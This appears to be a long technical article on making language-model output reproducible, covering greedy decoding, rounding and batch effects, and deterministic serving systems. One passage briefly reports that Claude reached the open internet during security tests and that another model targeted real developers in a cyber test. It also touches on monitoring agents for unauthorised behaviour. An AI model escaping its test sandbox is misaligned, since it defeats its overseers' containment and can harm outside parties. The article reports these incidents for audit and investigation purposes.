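# Designing high-assurance language-model deployments for reproducible output: temperature zero, structured outputs and provider choice

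## What it means to reproduce a language model's output

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next piece based on the text so far, then adds one of those pieces to the text. Running the same request twice often produces different texts. This hardly matters in casual use, but it is a problem for banks, insurers and security teams because people later ask them how a particular output came about. The most direct answer would be to run the model again and get the same output. An output is *reproducible* if a later run, under stated conditions, returns it again.

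The usual advice for getting reproducible output is to set the model's temperature to zero, ask for code, JSON or SQL instead of free prose, and choose a provider whose computation repeats bit for bit. How well this works depends on what must stay the same between runs and why.

For example, an online shop might use a model to help decide refunds. A customer asks for a refund 34 days after ordering. The parcel took six days to arrive, and the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The model receives the customer's message, the order record and the policy, and returns a recommendation with a short reason. It should recommend approval, because the customer asked 28 days after delivery.

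### From logits to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With temperature *T*, the probability of the token with logit *y<sub>i</sub>* is, as Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it,

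$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens. Say the recommendation has reached its decisive word and only two tokens are in play, "approve" with logit 2 and "refuse" with logit 1. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "approve" has a probability of 73%. At temperature 0.2 the division stretches the logits to 10 and 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%. At temperature 2 it drops to 62%.

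In ordinary sampling, the software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "approve" if the number is below 0.73. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Fixing the seed does not fix the probabilities, however, and if they shift even slightly, a number close to 0.73 can select the other token.

Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so in practice software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit. This is called *greedy decoding*, and the seed has no effect on it. In theory, the shop's model now approves every time. Hosted models still vary at this setting, mainly because rounding in the arithmetic changes with the number of requests a server processes together, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. One changed token can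 change the rest of the text, since every later token depends on it.

Greedy decoding also hides less likely outputs. The model still gives "refuse" a 27% probability, but anyone who looks only at greedy output will never see it. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making bit-identical output the default goal, because rare harmful outputs show up only when testers sample many times. This is a good argument about how to evaluate a model, but it has less force for an auditor with a question about one refund, who needs to reproduce that recommendation rather than see the distribution of possible ones.

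### Same bits, same text, same decision

"The same result" can mean at least three things. Two runs agree in their bits if every number in the computation is identical, including the logits. They agree in their text if the characters match, which can happen even when the logits differ in their last digits, as long as the same token has the highest logit at each step. They agree in their decision if, for example, both approve a refund, even if they word the reason differently. Identical bits at the final step give identical text, and identical text gives an identical decision if the same software extracts it, but the reverse does not hold in either case.

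A model can give the same answer in every run even when its text varies. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but the same text for only 36.8%. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, the figures were 95.2% and 0%. In college mathematics, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 50% of the questions, and the same text for none. These models date from 2024 and the figures are now out of date, but they show why a buyer learns little from a claim that a model is "deterministic" if it doesn't specify whether the text or the answer is reproducible.

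Whether generated code counts as reproduced depends on whether one compares the program's text or its results. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, had a group of cooperating models translate two insurance programs from R into Python, ten times each. Variable names, structure and comments differed from run to run, but every translation passed the same tests. For the simpler program, the calculated reserves agreed to floating-point precision all ten times.

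None of the three levels covers a change in the question's wording. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about H5N1 bird flu, uses "repeatability" for repeating an identical prompt and "reproducibility" for asking the same question in five different wordings. A refund system could return identical bits on every rerun and still decide differently for a customer who words the same request more curtly.

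### Regenerating an output or storing it

A year later, the shop can get its recommendation again either by rerunning the model or by opening a saved copy of the output.

Saving outputs is far easier than regenerating them. Hatzesberger and Nonneman cached the raw outputs in another of their case studies because temperature zero did not guarantee the same output twice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends archiving raw outputs, and treats temperature zero as one measure among several. Regenerating outputs is also harder with hosted models, according to the guidelines. OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a label for the configuration behind an output, lets users detect a configuration change but not restore the old configuration.

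Rerunning a model can reproduce its output exactly, at least on a small scale. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reran 400 test items on a fresh server, in two configurations for each of two models. All 800 repeated calls per model matched the originals token for token.

A saved copy shows what the output was, if nobody has altered it. To check that the model named in the log produced that output, or to find out what the model would have recommended had the parcel arrived a week earlier, someone has to run the model, and the same version must still exist.

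### Who wants regeneration

Auditors are the obvious group to need reproducible output, though they can answer many of their questions from a good log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents (models that act through software tools), gives the example of an auditor who asks which model processed a person's data on 15 March. The auditor can look this up without rerunning the model, but would need to regenerate the output to check that a recorded recommendation follows from the recorded inputs.

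Regulators differ in how firmly they expect reproducibility. Hatzesberger and Nonneman call it a professional and regulatory expectation in actuarial work. Singapore's financial regulator lists reproducibility and auditability among the areas in which banks should set standards for AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*. In the United States, three federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker quotes the sentence that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, so the guidance does not require banks to get reproducible output from language models.

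Incident investigators want both logs and reruns. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep complete activity logs and to report the exact model version, temperature and seed so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Recent large investigations have relied on saved transcripts. Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million of them after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute searched about 40,000 transcripts after an incident of its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

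An agent's behaviour is hard to reconstruct. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found that identical actions under fixed conditions left different reasoning traces and sequences of tool choices, while configuration files and directory layouts, which ordinary software writes, stayed the same. Part of the variation came from outside the model, from changing memory files and the responses of third-party services, which no decoding setting controls. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists reproducing incidents from reports as a problem for future research.

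Software testers have a more everyday reason to reproduce output, which is to find out why it changed. *NovaFabric* has an engineer say, "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." If the shop edits its instructions and a refusal turns into an approval, the tester has to know whether the edit or chance caused the change.

Customers may also want to check that their provider hasn't quietly swapped in a cheaper or less precise model, a risk that *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that customers recompute some outputs themselves and compare them with the provider's. Customers can already do this at temperature zero, but they need the model's weights, which rules out closed models. A dishonest provider could also pass these checks by serving the proper model at temperature zero and a worse one at every other setting.

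Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, bases a scheme for supervising agents on such comparisons. Zhou argues that if nobody can regenerate an output even approximately, no later check in software can tell authorised behaviour from unauthorised. The scheme scores two outputs by the share of character positions at which they agree. This is a harsh measure, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Across nine models at temperature zero, average scores for repeated outputs of the same model ranged from 0.169 (Kimi K2.5) to 0.987 (Claude Haiku 4.5). To allow for this, Zhou sets the pass mark at 0.98 for code and only 0.10 for prose. Outputs from *different* models scored 0.114 on average. Zhou describes this as well below the prose threshold, but it is above it, so a swapped model could well pass the prose check.

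### The three practices and their claims

Zhou recommends all three practices together for high-assurance deployments that lack a trusted execution environment, meaning hardware that can attest which program ran.

Temperature zero is supposed to make the same input produce the same text by removing the random draw. Many users assume that it does. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), for instance, fixed temperature at 0.0 on all seven models and gave reproducibility as the reason. The claim is true if the logits repeat exactly, or closely enough that the same token always ranks first.

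Structured output is said to help because a fixed format leaves fewer ways to say the same thing, so runs agree more often and software can compare them field by field. The shop would ask for a decision and a reason code instead of a paragraph. The bioassay team also used a fixed format. On the models it ran locally, a schema blocked every label outside the permitted list, but for Claude, which it reached through Amazon's cloud, it had to rely on instructions in the prompt. Zhou's evidence is mixed. The paper describes code-writing agents as perfectly deterministic, but also reports that repeated code outputs fell into two groups, one nearly identical and one matching in fewer than half of the positions. A fixed format also doesn't prevent the shop's decision from changing between runs, since "approve" and "refuse" are both valid values.

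The argument for an exact provider is that identical arithmetic yields identical logits, which greedy decoding needs to reproduce its output. *Grounded Inference* (2026) argues that a company cannot practically achieve bit-for-bit reproducibility across its computing clusters without giving up the parallel processing that makes large-scale use affordable. It recommends surrounding the model with ordinary deterministic code and giving the model only the work such code cannot do. The 800 matching calls per model came from a single research set-up, so they do not show whether reproducibility across clusters is feasible.

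### Repeatable and wrong

If the shop's model counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, then with greedy decoding and exact arithmetic it will refuse this customer every time, and an auditor's rerun will match the record. Repeatability won't alert the shop's engineers to the mistake, but it will help them find it once somebody complains.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error "self-consistent" when the greedy answer and 15 random samples all express the same wrong answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. For one Llama model, a detector based on disagreement among samples scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance.

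Reasoning at length before answering can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match when a question is repeated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so this is not an argument against using it, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again.

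Asking a different model works better. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. For the refund, a few lines of ordinary code that count the days from delivery would also work.

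## One prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. In an experiment published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero and with its reasoning mode off. The lab got 80 different completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

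All 1,000 completions agreed for the first 102 tokens, including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 8 completions can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 versions.

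The lab then replaced some of the model's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. The new kernels give the same results no matter how many requests the server processes together. With the same prompt and temperature, all 1,000 completions were now identical.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown from the new kernels on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU under vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard kernels. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code, and it gave no running times for the larger model.

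### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

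Language models commonly compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then does the same. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

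A longer sum can be added in more orders, so it has more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers with a true total of zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny. In every layer, a language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes.

### From a busier server to a different word

Rounding makes outputs vary only if the order of the additions changes. The order changes because servers process requests in batches and kernels adapt to the batch size. If 200 requests each need a long sum, the kernel can give each sum to its own core, which adds it up from beginning to end. With only two requests, this would leave most of the GPU's cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. Splitting a sum groups the additions differently, so the result can differ in the last digits.

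Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, where each value was a sum of 4,096 products as large as a million each. Repeating either calculation gave the same result.

Batch size depends on how busy the server is. If the same set of requests arrived together again, the server would return the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests. The online shop could submit the same refund case at 3 a.m. and at noon and get different logits because other customers were sending more requests at noon.

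Changing the batch size doesn't always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different output, starting at the 58th token. A single prompt can't show how common this is, but it shows that larger batches are not always worse. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results, which matters for anyone who would rather record the batch size than remove its effect.

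Greedy decoding picks a different token only if rounding differences change which token ranks first. If they move each logit by at most ε, this can happen only when the top two logits are less than 2ε apart. In the refund example, "approve" had a logit of 2 and "refuse" a logit of 1, so rounding would have to move both by half a point towards each other to reverse the decision. Yuan and colleagues recorded a much closer case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" ranked first with 46.65%, and "know" had 46.64%.

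Near-ties are also where rounding shifts probabilities most. *Beyond Reproducibility* repeated each of its measurements 50 times, on four models and four types of processor. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied much more between about 20% and 80% than near 0% or 100%. This follows from softmax. With two tokens whose logits differ by *g*, the first has probability

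$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p).$$

If *g* changes by 0.1, a probability of 50% therefore moves by about 2.5 percentage points and one of 99% by only 0.1.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched decoding with a deterministic reference on five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Among steps where the preceding text was still identical, only 0.3% to 1.3% produced a different token. In four of the models, when the token changed, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three, and it was in the top two at least 94% of the time. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about a tenth of the changes involved a token outside the top 50, and those are hard to describe as near-ties.

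*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) also found that the gap between the top two logits mattered most in whether a token changed. Du ran the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The error accumulated through the layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it did not.

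Even one change per thousand tokens can make two outputs look very different, because the model continues differently after "Queens" than after "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server batched them. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of their 512 tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

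Longer outputs are therefore more likely to change between runs. On a set of maths problems, Chu and colleagues measured a change in 0.48% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B. If every step carried that risk independently, the chance of an output staying the same would be 95% for 10 tokens, 62% for 100 tokens and 0.8% for 1,000 tokens. Real risks are less even, as the 102 matching tokens about Feynman show. The shop can still prevent a changed word in the reason from affecting the decision by having its model write the decision first.

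### Why GPU concurrency is mostly not to blame

A common explanation for varying output is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a running total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to how parallel threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper as an example of the common view.

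The part about rounding is right, but the forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, normally doesn't add contributions in order of arrival. GPUs have an operation that does this, the "atomic add", but programmers can get nearly the same speed by splitting a sum and combining the parts in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues also report that forward-pass kernels avoid atomic adds. One widely used attention kernel needs them for speed, but only in the backward pass, which is part of training.

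Experiments support this. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks with software tools, using two serving programs and weights stored at several levels of precision. It sent one request at a time and recomputed every prompt from scratch. In all ten configurations, a second run reproduced every token and every reported log-probability. The GPU's cores worked in parallel throughout, so any effect of an unpredictable finishing order should have appeared in at least some of those runs.

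Atil and colleagues had seen the same contrast earlier. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. The hosted version of the same model gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of college mathematics questions. They suspected that batching and caching caused the variation, but could not check without access to the hosts' servers.

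Thinking Machines Lab points out that services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem if their results depend on batch size. A company that blames GPU concurrency might therefore move its model to CPUs and still get varying output.

### Making the sums independent of the batch

The lab's remedy is *batch invariance*, meaning that a request's numerical results do not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Operations that treat each number separately usually have this property already. The lab had to change normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add numbers together.

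Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model within a manageable range. The version in most current models, RMSNorm, divides each of a token's *d* numbers by their root mean square and multiplies it by a learned weight:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Only the sum under the root depends on the order of addition. In a large batch, one core can handle all of a token's numbers. In a small batch, a fast kernel would split the sum among several cores. The simplest fix is never to split it, which leaves some cores idle, but the slowdown is small because small batches finish quickly anyway. A kernel could also split the sum the same way at every batch size.

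Matrix multiplication consists of many such sums. A kernel usually cuts the output into square tiles and gives each tile to one core. With tiles of 128 × 128, an output of 1,024 × 1,024 has only 64 tiles, too few to use all of a modern GPU's cores, so a fast kernel also splits the sums inside each tile. For small batches it may also switch to hardware instructions that can add numbers in a different order. The lab fixed this by using one kernel configuration for every batch size, which made the multiplications about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library.

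Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, it combines information from all the earlier ones, which the server keeps in a cache as "keys" and "values". The sums run over the length of the text, and their grouping can change with how the server divides that text as well as with the number of requests. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 tokens together takes four. The lab solves this by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so that the blocks are always the same.

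A second problem arises when the model generates text one token at a time. Each request then involves so little work that the kernel has to split the sum over earlier tokens to keep the GPU busy. Standard kernels set the number of pieces according to the load and divide the tokens evenly, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load.

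*Same Request, Different Answer* shows that how a server divides a text for processing can change the output even when it handles one request at a time. Servers often reuse cached keys and values when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. For Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights, one serving program produced different outputs in 37.4% of tasks depending on whether it reused the cache or recomputed it. With weights compressed to four bits, the figure was 82.5%. Each method reproduced its own outputs exactly when the researchers restored the same cache state, but a customer's request doesn't specify that state.

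When a model runs on several GPUs, they must add their partial results together, and this sum also has to be controlled. According to Gond and colleagues, one common method, which passes the numbers around a ring, is not batch-invariant, but a tree-shaped method is batch-invariant with the right settings.

The clearest independent test of the remedy is in Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. Suzuki had Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, judge whether medical device documents met given requirements. Eight senders submitted 70 prompts to one server, five times each. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from a run with one request at a time. With batch invariance off and everything else unchanged, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict changed on 5 of them. Batch invariance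 made the run 18% longer, much less than in the lab's first tests, though the model, hardware and prompts were different. Later serving systems try to reduce this slowdown further.

Suzuki also found that a scheduling setting can change outputs even when batch invariance is on. The server reads long prompts in portions, and this setting limits how many tokens it takes at once. When eight items ran together, lowering the limit from 16,600 to 4,096 tokens changed 122 of 776 outputs in one run and 114 in another. No outputs changed when items ran one at a time. Anyone who wants to regenerate outputs from such a system therefore has to record its scheduling settings as well as the model and prompt.

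### Precision and hardware

Batch invariance keeps the order of addition fixed. Another approach is to use more precise numbers, so that the order matters less. Yuan and colleagues tested this with greedy decoding on four models, each in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

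| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to almost three problems. The two reasoning models varied most. They write much longer texts, and their top two tokens often have similar probabilities. The first model's answers to the same problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

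Even in FP32, 2.2% of the first model's outputs on a larger set of 500 maths problems diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups, compared with over 90% in BF16. Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, but they can still change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged.

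Unlike batch invariance, more precise arithmetic also reduces differences between types of GPU. Suzuki's batch-invariant system gave identical results on two machines with the same type of GPU. When Suzuki moved it to a different type, NVIDIA's H100, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly. A bank that keeps its language model but switches to a different type of GPU may therefore be unable to regenerate old outputs.

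No batch size reliably avoids the problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, probabilities varied more as batches grew from 2 to 16, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study repeated prompts in the same hardware set-up and the second compared different numbers of GPUs. But neither supports a simple rule about batch size.

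### How far hosted models vary

In 2024, Atil and colleagues tested the five models on the eight tasks described earlier. They had no control over batches or hardware for most tests, so they measured what customers experienced. Across ten runs at temperature zero, accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15 percentage points.

The paper also reports a gap of up to about 70 points between the best and worst possible performance. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%, while the median run scored 31.5%. The gap means that some runs were right and others wrong on 72% of the questions, not that accuracy varied by 72 points between runs. For an auditor examining a single decision, this inconsistency is more worrying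 than a 15-point change in the average.

Longer outputs were less stable in these tests too, as one would expect if each extra token adds another chance of a near-tie. The paper suggests limiting output length, which is sensible for the shop's refund decisions, but a model that needs to reason at length may become less accurate if it has to stop early.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, try to express such variation as a single number. A model's *background temperature* is the temperature at which an ideal system, free of numerical noise, would vary as much as the real one does at zero. If *T<sub>n</sub>(I)* is the equivalent temperature under particular conditions *I*, such as a certain server load and type of hardware, the background temperature is the average over all the conditions that occur:

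$$T_{bg} = \mathbb{E}_{I}[T_n(I)]$$

Since no ideal system is available, Messina and Scotta used two small models on their own machines as references. They asked each one 200 questions, 32 times per question, at many temperatures, and recorded the share of answers to each question that matched the most common one. They then asked GPT-4.1 nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero and found the reference temperature with the most similar distribution of shares. That temperature was 0.05 for one reference model and 0.10 for the other, an average of 0.075. Using only 30 questions, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers were all identical. These models are now old.

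In the refund example, sampling at a temperature of 0.075 would select "refuse" less than twice in a million attempts, because its logit is one point lower. If the gap were only 0.1, it would select "refuse" about 21% of the time. So even a low background temperature can affect borderline cases, which are also the most likely to lead to complaints.

But the estimates are rough. Those from the two reference models differ by a factor of two for GPT-4.1 nano, and numerical noise isn't quite like sampling, because two requests under exactly the same conditions get the same output. The answers were also limited to 32 tokens. The 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a 32-token test would have estimated that deployment's background temperature as zero.

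## Serving software built to return identical output

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can choose serving software whose results do not depend on how busy the server is. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang each have a mode for this, which follows Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant approach. Researchers have since proposed faster alternatives, and one company sells bit-exact output as a hosted service. The systems differ mainly in speed and in whether the output stays the same when the number of GPUs changes. None is guaranteed to produce the same output on a different type of GPU.

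### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

The operator turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting one environment variable before starting the server. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM then uses deterministic kernels for attention and other operations, turns off some optimisations, and adds the partial results from several GPUs in a fixed order. The mode is still in beta and runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. A separate version of the page covers three Huawei product lines. The developers have tested the mode on a list of models that includes DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 and many versions of Qwen.

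SGLang has a similar switch. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the operator can choose among several libraries of attention kernels. With FlashInfer, one common choice, the server cannot reuse its cached work on text that several requests share. If all the online shop's refund requests began with the same policy, the server would have to process that policy again for every customer.

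Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes by comparing all the logits for the next token bit by bit, which reveals differences too small to change the text. They varied the other requests in the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server processed a long prompt, and whether the start of the prompt was cached. They also compared the logits after the server generated some text with the logits after it processed the same text in a prompt.

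On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's output matched in all 784 comparisons with both attention libraries tested. SGLang's did too with FlashAttention 3, but with Triton it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated and read text. On Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches under every kind of change. With FlashAttention 3, vLLM's output matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between portion sizes.

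Part of the explanation is that some of Gemma 3's attention layers use only the most recent stretch of text. FlashAttention 3 uses an upper limit on text length for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to cut off older text, and the result also affects how it divides up the sums. Another customer's long request can therefore change the rounding in a short one.

Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so the developers never promised it would return identical output. But vLLM ran the model in its identical-output mode anyway, so operators need to check the list themselves.

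Both modes also support random sampling with a fixed seed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that, in SGLang's mode, seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

Qin and colleagues then built their own serving program, Vosti, and used a computer to prove most of its determinism. The proof shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs that a request's kernels receive, and that the kernels perform the same operations on those inputs in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. Vosti's output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200 GPU, Vosti generated text 1.36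 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a simulated agent workload.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

A batch-invariant mode slows down every request, including those that nobody will need to regenerate. Gond and colleagues measured this on SGLang with Llama-3.1-8B. Ten ordinary requests generated a total of 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generated 911 tokens per second in the same situation.

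LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, generates text with the standard kernels and then checks it. The check relies on most kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever their input is the same size. Suppose the reason for a refund so far reads "The customer", and the server checks four tokens at a time.

1. The server generates three more tokens, "asked within thirty", in whatever batch is convenient.
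2. It runs the model again on "customer" and the three new tokens, in a pass whose size never changes. This gives a reference token for each position: "asked", "within" and "30".
3. It keeps "asked within", replaces "thirty" with "30" and continues from there. If all three tokens had matched, it would have kept them and gained a fourth from the check.
4. It overwrites the cached keys and values from the first step with those from the check, since rounding differences in the cache could affect later tokens.

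The first token of a reply needs no check because the server doesn't batch the prompt with arbitrary other prompts. Customers see later tokens only after they pass the check.

Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

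The operator can choose which requests to check. For example, the shop could ask for deterministic refund recommendations and let its chatbot's small talk vary. In Gond and colleagues' test at 12 requests per second, with 2% of requests deterministic, the median request took 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds on standard SGLang and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode.

This advantage has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and tested it with the same model on one H100 GPU. When 2% of requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42's median latency, calculated from their figures, was 20% to 26% above standard SGLang's, while that of SGLang's own deterministic mode was 39% to 49% above. LLM-42 was still faster than that mode when 10% of requests were deterministic, but much slower at 50%. SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in the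 newer version as in the older one, while LLM-42 ran at about the same speed in both. LLM-42 is therefore most useful to an operator who needs to reproduce only a small share of requests.

### Keeping the fast kernels for every request

CoRun, a system from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, makes every request deterministic by controlling the batches. Most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch size stays the same (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *CoRun*, 2026). CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone. During generation, it pads the batch to a fixed size, such as 256, with dummy entries and stops the attention kernel from splitting its sums, because the standard way of splitting depends on the other requests.

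On three large models, CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It does best on a busy server. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's once the fixed size exceeded 64. If the shop had only one active refund request, a server with a fixed size of 256 would compute 255 dummy entries alongside it.

The team tested determinism on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens each. Comparing such short texts would prove little on its own, but the test also required the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which should reveal most rounding differences even when the text is identical.

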